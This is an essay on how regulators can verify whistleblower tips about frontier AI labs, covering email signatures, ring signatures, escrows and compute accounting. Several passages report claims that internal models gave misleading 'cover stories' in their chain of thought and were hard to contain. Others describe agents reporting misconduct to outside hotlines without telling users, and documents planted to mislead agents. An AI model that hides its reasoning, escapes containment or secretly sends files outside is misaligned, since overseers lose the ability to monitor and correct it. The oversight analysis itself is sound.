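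On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, relied on more than two dozen unnamed people "familiar with the internal debates". Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

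OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. In their replies, neither company confirmed or denied what the sources said about the models.

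An overseer could start by separating the claims that records can test from those they can't:

| Statement | Type of claim | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The companies can't safely release their strongest models | Judgement | Release reviews and any written objections |
| Models were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests | Factual but vague | Logs of the containment tests, incident reports |
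| Models hid their reasoning or gave a misleading "cover story" | Factual, with some interpretation | The models' written reasoning, and logs of what they did |
| Unreleased models are far more powerful than public ones | Factual | Results for both on the same tests |
| Executives will choose profits over safety | Prediction | Minutes of earlier decisions to delay or go ahead |
| Staff have debated keeping future models internal | Factual | Meeting notes and messages |

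People at frontier AI companies had already publicly expressed judgements similar to those in the report. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and Altman had praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits across the industry. The unnamed sources' statements about tests are more useful to a regulator than these judgements.

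Many AI models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer or act. Developers read these steps, or have software read them, to catch dangerous behaviour. Mills claims that the most advanced internal models sometimes leave out their real reasoning or write a false version of it. If a model wrote that it was checking a file's permissions while its commands copied a password, an investigator with both the chain of thought and the command log could see the mismatch and count how often this happened in each version of the model.

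Named sources already provide some support for part of this claim. Korbak and colleagues write that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, and that Korbak had looked for the cause of a decline in OpenAI's "Astra-class models". According to Koch, OpenAI's own paper on GPT-6 Astra also describes it as harder to monitor. But a model can be hard to monitor simply because it writes down less, so difficulty in monitoring it would not confirm that it produces cover stories.

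The claim about containment is too vague to investigate. A model might have escaped through a gap that testers left open on purpose, or it might have reached the company's real systems. An official would need to know which model was involved, what safeguards were in place and what the model reached. If a developer reported no containment problems in its latest internal-use summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, the Axios article would be a good reason to ask for an explanation.

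### How many sources is two dozen?

The strength of this evidence depends on how the more than two dozen people learned what they told Axios. Someone can be familiar with a debate without having seen the test that started it. Mills also describes a debate that reached beyond the two companies, so some of her sources may have heard about the models from friends who work at them.

Five matching reports are much stronger evidence if each person observed the event independently than if four are repeating what the fifth told them. Suppose a person is three times as likely to make a claim about a test if it is true as if it is false, and an official starts with odds of 1 to 10 that it is true. If five people each observed the test independently, the official should multiply the odds by three five times, or by 243 in total, which makes them about 24 to 1 in favour. If only one person saw the test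 and the other four repeated that person's account, the official should multiply by three only once. The odds are then 3 to 10, and the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

Real sources usually fall somewhere between these cases. Two engineers may have read the same test report but noticed different things in it. Staff at rival companies may seem independent, but people move between the companies and talk to each other. A mistake shared by several accounts is a sign that they have a common origin. If three people give the same wrong date for a test, they have probably read the same memo.

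Reporters know who their sources are and can ask whether they ran a test, read the results or heard about them from a colleague, but they will rarely tell a regulator the answers. A regulator that receives its own tips can ask the senders directly, though this is difficult without a two-way anonymous channel, and an honest answer may narrow down who could have sent the tip.

Even if every source formed an opinion independently, the word "many" would still be questionable, because people who agree to speak to a reporter are not a random sample of two companies' staff. Finding out how common the fear is would require a survey that also reached employees who weren't worried.

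### Confidentiality, and whether staff trust internal channels

AI companies have good reasons to keep some of this information confidential. Transformer reported that executives fear staff could use whistleblowing as an excuse to release trade secrets, or that the company could become unmanageable. Leaks can also damage safety work. Korbak and colleagues write that the article about Astra undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor.

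An internal report can also lead to faster action. An engineer who tells her manager about a dangerous test in the morning might see it stopped by the afternoon, while the European AI Office might take weeks to decide whether it could handle the case. Koch, who campaigns for outside protections, told Transformer that well-run internal systems reduce misconduct and catch risks early.

OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer found the policy quite general and lacking in specific guarantees for employees who use it. By December 2025, Anthropic was preparing to publish one too. Meta and Alphabet did not answer when Transformer asked whether they would do the same. Another company, which Koch declined to name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems.

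The evidence on whether staff trust internal channels is limited and mixed. The three dismissed researchers themselves write that, until that week, OpenAI staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. So many would probably not have signed if they had expected punishment for any dissent.

Other employees used internal routes without much success. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two of them warned OpenAI's executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. Constantin's version is third-hand, since it comes from the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. OpenAI's emails from those months could confirm the employees' account.

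OpenAI later ran its new monitoring system on a replay of the incident, and the system flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests the two employees had identified a real weakness. But an incident is easier to catch in a replay, because the developers already know what went wrong.

Going to the board has not always felt safe either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo criticising the company's cybersecurity and shared it with board members after a serious incident. OpenAI fired him in 2024. By his account, summarised in *OpenAI #8* by the AI blogger thezvi, the company told him it would not have fired him without the memo. OpenAI cited a leak of information, and later said that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

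A Transformer writer who has worked with many whistleblowers observed that almost all of them had tried an official channel before approaching the press. But reporters seldom meet employees whose managers fixed the problem, so this observation can't show how often internal channels work.

Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many reports they receive and what happens to them. Koch calls this "Level 2 transparency", and OpenAI had not committed to it by December 2025. The numbers would still need careful interpretation, because three reports in a year could mean that a company has few problems or that its staff don't trust the channel. An overseer could learn more by reviewing each serious incident to find out who had seen the danger beforehand, whether they had reported it, and what their managers did next.

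## Checking a leak from an unknown source

Meta confirmed that the leaked rules for its chatbots were real, so nobody else had to authenticate them. When a company denies a leak or refuses to comment, officials have to check for themselves whether the document is genuine, the sender is an insider and the claim is true.

Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Suppose an official receives a leaked email in which a manager at an AI company writes, "Leave the sixth biology run out of the report." The email may be genuine even if the source is a hacker who never worked there. Or the source may be an employee who misunderstood the email because they didn't know that, an hour later, the manager told someone else the sixth run had used the wrong model. And even if the email is forged, the company might still have hidden a failed test.

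### Email signatures

The official can check the email with DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), a standard that many mail servers use to sign outgoing messages. Engineers developed it to fight spam and phishing, but it also lets a third party test whether anyone has altered a message since the server signed it.

*How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered* (Levine, 2016) outlines how a company's mail server signs an email. The server first computes a hash of the body, a short code that changes if anyone changes a single character. It adds this hash to the headers, which also hold details such as the sender and the date. It then hashes the important headers and signs the result with the company's private key. The company publishes the matching public key in the internet's domain name system, so anyone with the original file can check the signature. If it is valid, the body and the signed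 headers have not changed since a server with the company's key signed them.

Levine checked a couple of the emails that WikiLeaks published during the 2016 American election campaign and found their DKIM signatures valid. The following year, reporters had to authenticate emails from Marc Kasowitz, one of President Trump's lawyers. His firm's server did not use DKIM, but ProPublica's *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC* explains that Google had added a similar signature when the emails arrived in Gmail, so the reporters could confirm that their copies matched what the recipient had received.

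Bloomberg News (2025) used signatures, metadata and outside sources to test thousands of emails to and from the financier Jeffrey Epstein. DKIM signatures validated roughly 45 per cent of the messages from 2013 to 2022. That share rose from about 20 per cent in 2013 to nearly two-thirds by 2020, as more mail services adopted DKIM.

A genuine email can have an invalid signature or none at all. Some servers change the spacing of a message in transit, and companies replace their keys, so a genuine old email can fail the signature check. An agency that receives a leaked email should therefore save the company's public key the same day.

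A valid signature identifies the company's domain but not the person who wrote the email, who may have used a colleague's account. It also covers only one message, so a source could send ten genuine emails and leave out an eleventh in which the manager explained the decision. Bloomberg News found evidence that someone had deleted some of the Epstein emails, and checking the signatures on the rest could not show what was missing.

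Staff at AI companies also discuss their work in chat programs and shared documents, which have no DKIM signatures. Even when an email is signed, ordinary forwarding strips out the headers needed to check the signature, so the source has to send the original file. That file normally includes the recipient's address, which could identify the source.

### Forgeries made with AI

In January 2026, a Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer accused a food delivery company of giving drivers a "desperation score" and hiding well-paid orders from the most desperate. The post received 86,000 upvotes. Some news outlets lent credibility to the allegations before other journalists exposed the evidence as fake, according to *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (Jones, 2026).

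When the reporter Casey Newton asked for proof, the user sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and, the next morning, an 18-page technical paper full of charts and formulas. The paper fooled Newton at first, according to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, but he became suspicious when the user could not suggest any colleagues who might help explain it. He then gave the badge photo to Google's AI model, Gemini, which found a SynthID watermark, used to mark images made with Google's tools. The user disappeared after Newton asked for his name and LinkedIn profile. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company also found mistakes in the paper.

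Uber told reporters that Uber Eats has no employee badges, according to NBC News' *A person claiming to be a food delivery company 'whistleblower'*, which exposed the source's badge as fake. Comparing the badge with company records was simpler than checking it for a watermark, and would have worked even if the forger had used a tool that doesn't add one.

The Verge ran the 586-word post through eight tools for detecting AI writing. Five classified it as likely AI-generated, two classified it as human-written, and one was inconclusive. One text can't establish any tool's error rate, but an official who used only one of the eight could easily have got the wrong answer.

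Correctly detecting AI writing might not help much in judging a tip, because a real insider might have used a language model to disguise her style in a true report. The watermark is also ambiguous. Gemini's answer was that Google AI had "edited or generated" the image, and a real employee might use the same software to blur her name on a real badge.

Newton writes that he would once have found the 18-page paper credible largely because of the time it would have taken to write. A forger can now generate one in minutes, so officials should give little weight to length and technical polish and look for details they can compare with records the forger hasn't seen. An AI regulator may hold a developer's confidential safety reports, which would show how the company names its tests and numbers its models. Someone working only from public material would probably get some of these details wrong.

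A forger who alters a real document is harder to catch, since she may need to change only one number. Leaks can also mix real and forged files. Newton cites the emails that Russian military intelligence leaked from Emmanuel Macron's campaign in 2017, among which the real messages made the fake ones more believable. Officials should therefore test each file separately.

Metadata can expose a careless forgery, such as a memo dated March with a creation date in May. But forgers can edit metadata. Missing metadata isn't suspicious, because a cautious source may have removed it to protect herself.

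### Ring signatures

Newton asked for his source's name because he had no other good way to confirm where the source worked. *How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) describes a way to prove membership of a group without giving a name. In its example, a cabinet member wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. An ordinary signature would identify him, but without a signature the journalist couldn't tell that the message came from the cabinet. A ring signature lets him prove that a cabinet member signed the message without revealing which one.

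Each member of the ring needs a public key, which anyone may see, and a matching private key, which only its owner has. In the RSA system, a public key is a pair of numbers, n and e. Anyone can use it to turn a number x into y by calculating xᵉ and taking the remainder after dividing by n. Only someone with the private key can efficiently work back from y to x. The scheme adjusts this calculation slightly so that every member's numbers fit the same range.

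For a ring of three, the signature must satisfy this equation:

E(y₃ ⊕ E(y₂ ⊕ E(y₁ ⊕ v))) = v

E is an encryption function whose key is a hash of the message. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings of bits and writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they match. The calculation starts with a random value, v, and has to end with the same value, which closes the ring. If the second member is the real signer, she proceeds as follows:

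1. She hashes her message to get the encryption key.
2. She picks v, x₁ and x₃ at random.
3. She uses her two colleagues' public keys to calculate y₁ and y₃.
4. She calculates forwards from the v at the start and backwards from the v at the end to find the only y₂ that closes the ring.
5. She uses her private key to find the x₂ that produces this y₂.

The source sends the message with the three public keys, v and the three x values. The recipient uses the public keys to calculate the y values, hashes the message and checks the equation. A forger without any of the three private keys could not find x values that satisfy it.

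The recipient can't tell which x value came from a private key and which two the signer picked at random. For any message and v, all the sets of x values that close the ring are equally likely, whoever signs. Even someone with unlimited computing power could only guess, with a one in three chance of being right. The calculation is quick enough for rings of hundreds of people. The other members don't have to agree, and may never know that someone has used their keys.

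A regulator would need a trustworthy list of which keys belong to the company's employees to rely on the signature. Some engineers have public keys for signing code, but a biologist or a manager may not. The company might also refuse to confirm who owns which keys. If even one key in the ring belonged to an outsider, that outsider could have signed the message.

A ring signature shows that a source belongs to a group, called the ring, without showing which member she is. The regulator learns more about her from a small ring, but she is easier to identify because she is hidden among fewer people. A ring of all the company's employees would not help if her message included something only five of them knew. She could also expose herself by signing two messages with different rings, if the recipient knew that the same person sent both and hers was the only key in both rings.

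Rivest and colleagues also describe a version that lets the signer prove later that she wrote the message. She generates the random x values from a secret seed, which she can reveal when she wants to come forward. An AI whistleblower could use this version to claim a reward or to show a court that she made the disclosure. But if her employer found the seed on her computer, it could identify her.

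### Proving control of a company email address

More employees have a work email address than a published key. An employee could use a work email to prove that she holds a message with a valid DKIM signature from the company's domain. If she used a zero-knowledge proof, she could do this without revealing anything else.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets a user prove that an email carries a company's valid signature while revealing only part of the email. The user's computer checks the signature privately and extracts only the text that an agreed pattern selects, such as the part of the sender's address after the @ sign. It then produces a proof that the recipient can check against the company's public key without seeing the rest of the email. On a recent laptop,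 the software took as little as 3.8 seconds to make a proof and about a fifth of a second to check one.

Proof that someone has an email signed by a company doesn't show that they work there, since customers and rejected job applicants have such emails too. Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes a solution that Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab developed with Psst, a non-profit that helps whistleblowers. Their prototype generates a random grocery list, which the employee sends from her work address to her personal one. She uploads the signed email, and the system checks the signature and the list before giving her a credential. An outsider who had only received an email from the company would not have one containing that list.

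Whoever runs the server that checks the email might see the source's address. A zero-knowledge proof could hide the address, but the company's mail system may still have a copy of the list. If the regulator kept the list and later had to disclose its case file, the company could search its mail for the list to find out who sent it. The regulator should therefore delete the list after the check, if the rules on preserving records allow it.

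The lab also built two alternatives. One proves that a site such as LinkedIn has verified the user's work email, and it can also work for former employees. The other checks whether the user is connected to the company's network, and disguises the connection as a visit to an ordinary website. Using it goes against SecureDrop's advice not to connect from the office, and a visitor on the same network might pass the check.

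The email proofs are reliable only if the company doesn't misuse its mail server. A company that wanted to discredit the channel could sign any number of messages and send the regulator false tips from supposed employees. Even a genuine proof shows only that the sender has a company email address, which a receptionist may have as well as a biologist.

A source who leaks an email could also protect herself with a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a signed message contains the words "leave the sixth biology run out of the report" without revealing who received it. But the full sentence might be "It would be dishonest to leave the sixth biology run out of the report," so officials should ask for the whole message with only the identifying details hidden.

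### Questions, second witnesses and escrows

If officials have a two-way channel, they can ask the sender questions that only someone close to the test could answer. A regulator with the company's confidential safety report could ask which contractor ran the first biology test and check the answer against the report. Someone guessing at three such questions, each with four plausible answers, would get all three right about once in 64 attempts. But a hacker who had stolen the report would also get them right, and an honest employee from another team might not know the answers. The answers can help officials decide how much time to spend on the tip, but each one may also narrow down who the sender could be.

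A second witness would help more, but people may not want to come forward first. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed that a trusted intermediary hold each allegation until it receives another against the same person. People using the escrow would not know whether anyone had reported before them. Unless the two accusers had colluded, the second could not have copied the first, so their matching accounts would be better evidence than two that appeared after a news story.

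Callisto, an American non-profit, runs an escrow of this kind for survivors of sexual assault. It asks for the state where the incident happened, contact details and an identifier for the perpetrator, such as a phone number or social media account. Rajan explained that only a lawyer can decrypt an entry, and only when another user has named the same perpetrator.

Most entries in such systems probably never find a match. DLaw Group's *Callisto* reports that about one in 40 users has matched. MyChesCo's *Military Assault Estimates Fall, but Most Cases Go Unreported* reports that CATCH, a similar program in the US military, has produced 203 matches from 3,571 submissions since 2019, or about one for every 18. An unmatched accusation may still be true, since the accused may have only one victim, or only one who uses the system.

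Ayres and Unkovic recognised that some allegations would stay in escrow forever, and wanted people to keep the right to report directly. They expected escrows to be most useful where people underreport wrongdoing and more than one person is likely to know about it. A test result that five researchers saw would meet the second condition, but a manager's private instruction to one of them would not.

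Psst's escrow matches reports by company and subject. The Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* gives "AI safety" as an example of a subject. For a frontier developer, that subject would be too broad, because a report about a biology test would match one about children using a chatbot. A subject that named the test would avoid false matches, but reports from two witnesses might describe the same test differently and never match. The operator would also need to prevent one employee from filing twice, without finding out who she was.

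Someone who waits for a matching report may lose a reward, because the False Claims Act lets only the first person to bring a claim collect it. Ayres and Unkovic argue that a person with too little proof to win alone might still prefer to wait. For AI, the delay itself is a bigger problem than a lost reward. An employee who thinks a model may escape from its test environment this week should not have to wait for a colleague to agree, so an AI escrow would need an option to release a report at once.

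### An undisclosed training run

Suppose a law required developers to declare any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold SB 53 uses. An engineer reports that her company trained a model on 40,000 chips for 90 days and never declared the run.

Officials can first estimate whether a run of that size would have crossed the threshold. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that speed in practice, 90 days of training comes to:

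40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

At 30 per cent, the total would be about 0.9 × 10²⁶, and the company would not have had to declare the run. The estimate is a good reason to investigate, but officials could not show a violation without the company's records.

If an anonymous engineer names the data centre and the dates, the oversight body can demand the scheduling logs, which show what jobs ran on which chips. It can then compare the declared work with the total work the chips could have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this compute accounting. If the declared jobs make up only 60 per cent of that total, the company has to explain the rest.

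The company might reply that the chips were idle. The electricity supplier's records could test that, because busy chips use much more power. But if the company replied that the chips had been serving customers, power records alone might not be enough to check the claim. Officials could then ask for customer traffic logs and checkpoints, the copies of a model that engineers save during training. If the company rented the chips, the cloud provider should also have usage records that the company can't edit.

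### A suppressed test result

Officials who repeated the sixth biology evaluation would need to run it many times, because language models can answer the same question differently each time.

If the source alleged that the model gave dangerous answers in 30 of 100 attempts, and the company had reported a rate of 2 per cent, another 100 attempts would probably show which figure was closer to the truth. A smaller difference would be harder to detect. A model with a true rate of 2 per cent would give five or more dangerous answers in 100 attempts about one time in 20, so a result of five could be due to chance. In 1,000 attempts, the same model would give about 20 dangerous answers, and a result of 50 would be very unlikely by chance.

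Officials would also have to test the original version of the model with its original settings. If the company had since added a safety filter, the current product could pass even though the tip was true.

An outside evaluator could run the repeat test for an agency that has no biologists. Experts may disagree about whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon, so the people scoring the answers should not know what the source alleged.

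Repeat testing can confirm the danger but not the cover-up, for which officials would still need the company's records or a witness.

### Insider reports in treaty verification

Governments that agreed to limit AI would have to check each other's compliance, often without the power to demand a rival's records. Baker and colleagues examined six ways to check AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

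Baker and colleagues compare the strengths and weaknesses of the six methods without ranking them. They describe only whistleblower programs as "implementation-ready", because these programs need no new technology. The hardware methods could eventually give more precise answers, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around those methods until researchers make substantial progress. They treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements to all six.

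It is unclear how well whistleblower programs would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each participant had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting in a given year, the chance of at least one tip that year would be about 18 per cent for a secret project with 20 people and about 87 per cent for one with 200. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower.

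Insiders could be especially useful for finding hidden data centres, because an engineer who works at one can report its address, while sensors in declared buildings can't detect chips elsewhere. Inspectors would still have to confirm what was inside, and the accused government might refuse to let them in. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. A rival could exploit this rule by sending false tips about military sites that the accused government has legitimate reasons to keep secret.

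## Weighing false reports against detected violations

An AI regulator may get false tips from a rival government, and it will also get them from people who misread a chart, hold a grudge or hope for a reward. Checking false tips takes staff time and can put an innocent company under suspicion, but a regulator that ignored every doubtful tip would miss true ones.

### How much wrongdoing tips uncover

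Some of the most detailed figures come from research on workplace fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people enriched themselves by misusing their employer's money or property. Tips first exposed 43 per cent of the cases, and internal audit came next with 15 per cent. Employees sent 55 per cent of the tips, and 14 per cent were anonymous.

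The study includes only frauds that somebody discovered and an examiner chose to submit, so its figures can't show how many frauds nobody noticed or how many other tips were wrong. Employers also usually want to catch people who steal from them. An AI company may be less keen to learn that its managers hid a failed safety test, so tips could uncover a quite different share of such cases.

ACFE's data gives a rough idea of what earlier detection is worth. In organisations with a hotline or another formal reporting channel, the median fraud lasted 11 months and cost $100,000. In organisations without one, it lasted 17 months and cost $150,000. A typical fraud in the study cost $9,400 a month, so ending it six months sooner would save about $56,000, close to the actual difference of $50,000. But organisations with hotlines probably have better auditors too, so the hotlines may account for only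 part of the difference.

Tips are also fairly slow. Frauds uncovered by a tip had lasted a median of 12 months, compared with seven for those caught by automated monitoring. Software can flag a strange payment the same day if somebody has written a rule for it, whereas a tip depends on a person noticing the problem and deciding to report it. An AI regulator would want both, since tips can reveal kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to write a rule for.

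A large number of internal reports is often a sign that a company is well run. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. They found that companies with more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines, according to U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*. They also found that companies used their hotlines less if they were growing rapidly, had weak internal controls or showed signs of manipulating their earnings, as quoted in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower hotlines a clear return on investment*.

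These are associations, so they don't prove that a hotline prevents lawsuits. Good managers may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a fast-growing AI company has few problems just because its hotline receives few reports. A regulator that publicly ranked companies by their number of internal reports would also give them a reason to discourage reporting.

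Second-hand reports deserve more attention than they often get. Welch writes in NAVEX's *The value of whistleblowing and hotline reporting* that they proved more valuable and credible than people had thought. NAVEX sells hotline systems and supplied the data, so it has an interest in the result. But second-hand reports matter for anonymous channels because a source who heard about a failed test from a colleague is harder to identify than one who ran it.

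### Why an unconfirmed report may be true

The FAA found violations in only about 8.5 per cent of the whistleblower complaints that the Seattle Times counted, but it had dismissed many of the others without fact-finding. Even after a full investigation, a true report can remain unconfirmed because someone deleted the records or the only other witness refused to talk.

Anonymous reports are hard to compare with named ones because investigators can't question an anonymous source. Suppose a regulator receives 100 of each, and half of each group are true. Investigators can telephone the named sources, so they confirm 40 of the 50 true named reports, but they confirm only 25 of the 50 true anonymous ones. The substantiation rate is 40 per cent for named reports and 25 per cent for anonymous ones, although both groups contained the same number of true reports. A fairer comparison would use only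 reports that staff could check from records, without help from the source.

An unsuccessful investigation should lower an official's confidence in a tip, by an amount that depends on how likely the investigation was to find a real violation. If each tip has a 30 per cent chance of being true, and an investigation would find a real violation half the time, officials would confirm 15 out of 100 tips. Of the 85 they couldn't confirm, 15 would be true, or about 18 per cent. The regulator should keep those files, because investigators might learn where to look from a second tip about the same test.

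### When a tip is worth investigating

An official can decide whether to investigate by comparing what a true finding is worth with what a false lead costs. Let p be the probability that the tip is true and B the benefit of confirming it. H is the harm from pursuing a false tip, such as the innocent company's legal bills, and c is the cost of the investigation. The official pays c either way, gains B if the tip is true and causes H if it is false. On average, investigating is worthwhile if:

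pB − (1 − p)H − c > 0

Rearranging this gives the lowest probability at which the official should go ahead:

p > (H + c) / (B + H)

Suppose B is 100, H is 3 and c is 2, in units of €10,000. Confirming a true tip is then worth €1 million, and an investigation costs €20,000. The threshold is 5/103, or about 4.9 per cent. The official should investigate even a tip that is 90 per cent likely to be wrong, because the net benefit of one true tip is about twice the combined cost of nine false ones.

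The threshold depends heavily on B. If confirming the tip were worth only 20, the official would need a probability of about 22 per cent. If it were worth 1,000, which might be low for a tip about help with a biological weapon, 0.5 per cent would be enough. B should include only what the tip adds, so it would be low for a violation the company was about to disclose anyway.

The formula also assumes that an investigation will confirm any true tip. If investigations confirm only half of true tips, the expected benefit of investigating one falls from 100 to 50, and the threshold rises to about 9.4 per cent. Better access to records therefore makes weaker tips worth pursuing. A body such as California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no clear power to inspect a company, would have to set a higher threshold than the European AI Office.

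H is also hard to price. An AI developer that delays a release for a month because of a false accusation could lose far more than €30,000. Officials can keep H low by quietly asking for a few documents before they announce anything, which would also help protect the source.

### A flood of machine-written tips

A regulator can't fully investigate every tip, so staff first check each one quickly. Suppose an office receives 1,000 tips a year, of which 50 are true. The check passes 80 per cent of the true tips and 10 per cent of the false ones, so 40 true and 95 false tips go on to a full investigation. The office loses ten true tips at the first check, but about 30 per cent of the tips it investigates are true, which is well above the threshold and makes the investigations clearly worthwhile.

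Now suppose someone uses a language model to send 10,000 more false tips. A reward hunter might do this hoping that one succeeds, or a company might do it to bury a real complaint. If the check works as well on these as on other false tips, it passes another 1,000 of them. The office now has 1,135 tips to investigate, of which only 40 (3.5 per cent) are true. That is below the threshold, so investigating all of them would not be worthwhile.

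| | True tips passed | False tips passed | Share true | Net value of investigating all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tips | 40 | 95 | 30% | 3,445 |
| 11,000 tips, same check | 40 | 1,095 | 3.5% | −1,555 |
| 11,000 tips, better check | 40 | 110 | 27% | 3,370 |

The better check in the last row passes 1 per cent of false tips and still passes 80 per cent of true ones, which restores almost all of the original value. The office would break even with a smaller improvement, passing about 7 per cent of false tips.

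The first check also costs money. At €1,000 a tip, checking 1,000 tips would cost €1 million, and checking 11,000 would cost €11 million. The office would still benefit overall from the better check, but it would have to find an extra €10 million in its budget before it saw any benefit, while an attacker might spend a few hundred euros.

Staff could also run a second check on the 1,135 tips that passed the first. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would leave 32 true tips and about 110 false ones. But a polished forgery that fools one official may well fool the next, so the second check should examine different evidence, such as whether the source can prove that they work for the company, or whether the test they describe appears in the developer's confidential safety report.

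Officials can also look for a record of an earlier internal complaint. In half of Beri and Baker's 30 cases, the whistleblower first reported to someone inside the organisation. If a source says she raised the omitted test with her manager in May, a regulator with the power to demand documents can ask for that month's complaints about safety testing. A missing record wouldn't show that she was lying, since the other half of the sample went straight to an outsider.

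This assumes that the office can hire more investigators when there is more to investigate. If it can handle only 50 cases a year, some tips above the threshold will have to wait. Each investigation then keeps staff from working on another case, so they should start with the tips that have the highest expected value. A tip with a 10 per cent chance of exposing hidden biological risks may deserve priority over one that would almost certainly expose a paperwork offence.

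### What happened at curl

The curl project, which maintains a free data-transfer program used in billions of devices, has already had to deal with many false reports. It began paying outsiders to report security flaws in 2019, and by July 2025 it had spent more than $90,000 on 81 genuine ones. That month its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20 per cent of the year's submissions were "AI slop", meaning worthless reports produced with AI. Only about 5 per cent were real vulnerabilities, a much lower share than in earlier years.

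The project stopped paying rewards at the start of February 2026, and in March it moved its reporting back to HackerOne, a commercial platform for vulnerability reports. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), slop was no longer a problem by then. Almost every report involved AI, but about 15 or 16 per cent described a real vulnerability, and many others identified an ordinary bug. Developers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

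The developers now had more good reports than they could comfortably handle. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. In mid-2025, curl had received two reports a week, of which 5 per cent were genuine, or roughly one real flaw every ten weeks. One report a day with 15 per cent genuine means about one real flaw a week. Stenberg wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

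It is hard to say how much the end of rewards contributed, because AI models were improving over the same months. Moving between platforms may also have deterred some careless reporters.

An AI regulator might not see the same improvement in the quality of reports. Anyone can download curl's code, so a language model can analyze it, find a flaw and write a program that demonstrates the flaw for the developers to run. A model without access to a company's internal test logs has nothing comparable to analyze. It can write a convincing account of a hidden test, as the false food delivery whistleblower's 18-page paper showed, but better writing doesn't make the account more likely to be true. The nearest equivalent to a curl report would be a set of prompts that makes a public model give dangerous answers. A regulator could try those prompts, and it should expect AI tools to produce many good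 reports of this kind.

### Reports from AI agents

An AI system inside a company may have evidence that an outside model lacks. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay in favour of AI whistleblowing, notes that agents working on AI research can read a company's files and Slack messages, and that AI monitors can read the logs of human users and other agents. It argues that developers could probably train such systems to investigate signs of misconduct and report them where appropriate. In one of its examples, the agent reports through the company's internal whistleblowing channel without telling the user.

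Outside channels for AI agents now exist as well. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (September 2026) reported that, after a series of incidents, two new hotlines were letting agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose online profile describes him as chief scientist at Redwood Research, offers a hotline meant only for AIs. His profile gives the address and asks humans to message him some other way. It also lists encryption keys, so that an agent can send a message only he can read. The same keys appear on the hotline's website and on his page on the code-sharing site GitHub, and he tells visitors not to trust them if they don't match.

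A channel can ask humans not to use it but can't keep them out, so a person could easily pose as an agent. Even a report from a real agent might be wrong in ways that a human's would not. Someone could plant a document in the agent's files to make it believe a crime had taken place. The agent might also report an invented scandal from a safety test as fact. If a thousand copies of one model read the same planted document and send the same warning, the recipient has in effect heard from one witness.

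The agent's operator may also have logged everything the agent did. That would help a regulator, which could demand the log and see which files the agent had read. But the log would leave the agent with little anonymity, and it could expose a human colleague who had asked the agent to look into the matter.

Companies can fairly object to outside hotlines because an agent that sends internal files to a stranger may be leaking trade secrets, which a developer could reasonably treat as a safety incident in its own right. A channel to the company's own safety staff would avoid this risk, though it would be less useful if the misconduct involved those staff. A regulator that accepted reports from agents should count them separately from human tips until it knows how many prove accurate.

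### Acting on a tip without exposing its source

If a regulator inspects a company only after receiving a believable tip, managers can infer from any inspection that somebody has talked. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analysed this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). In their model, an official wants to act against wrongdoing, a potential informant knows whether it has happened, and the wrongdoer can threaten to punish the informant if the official intervenes.

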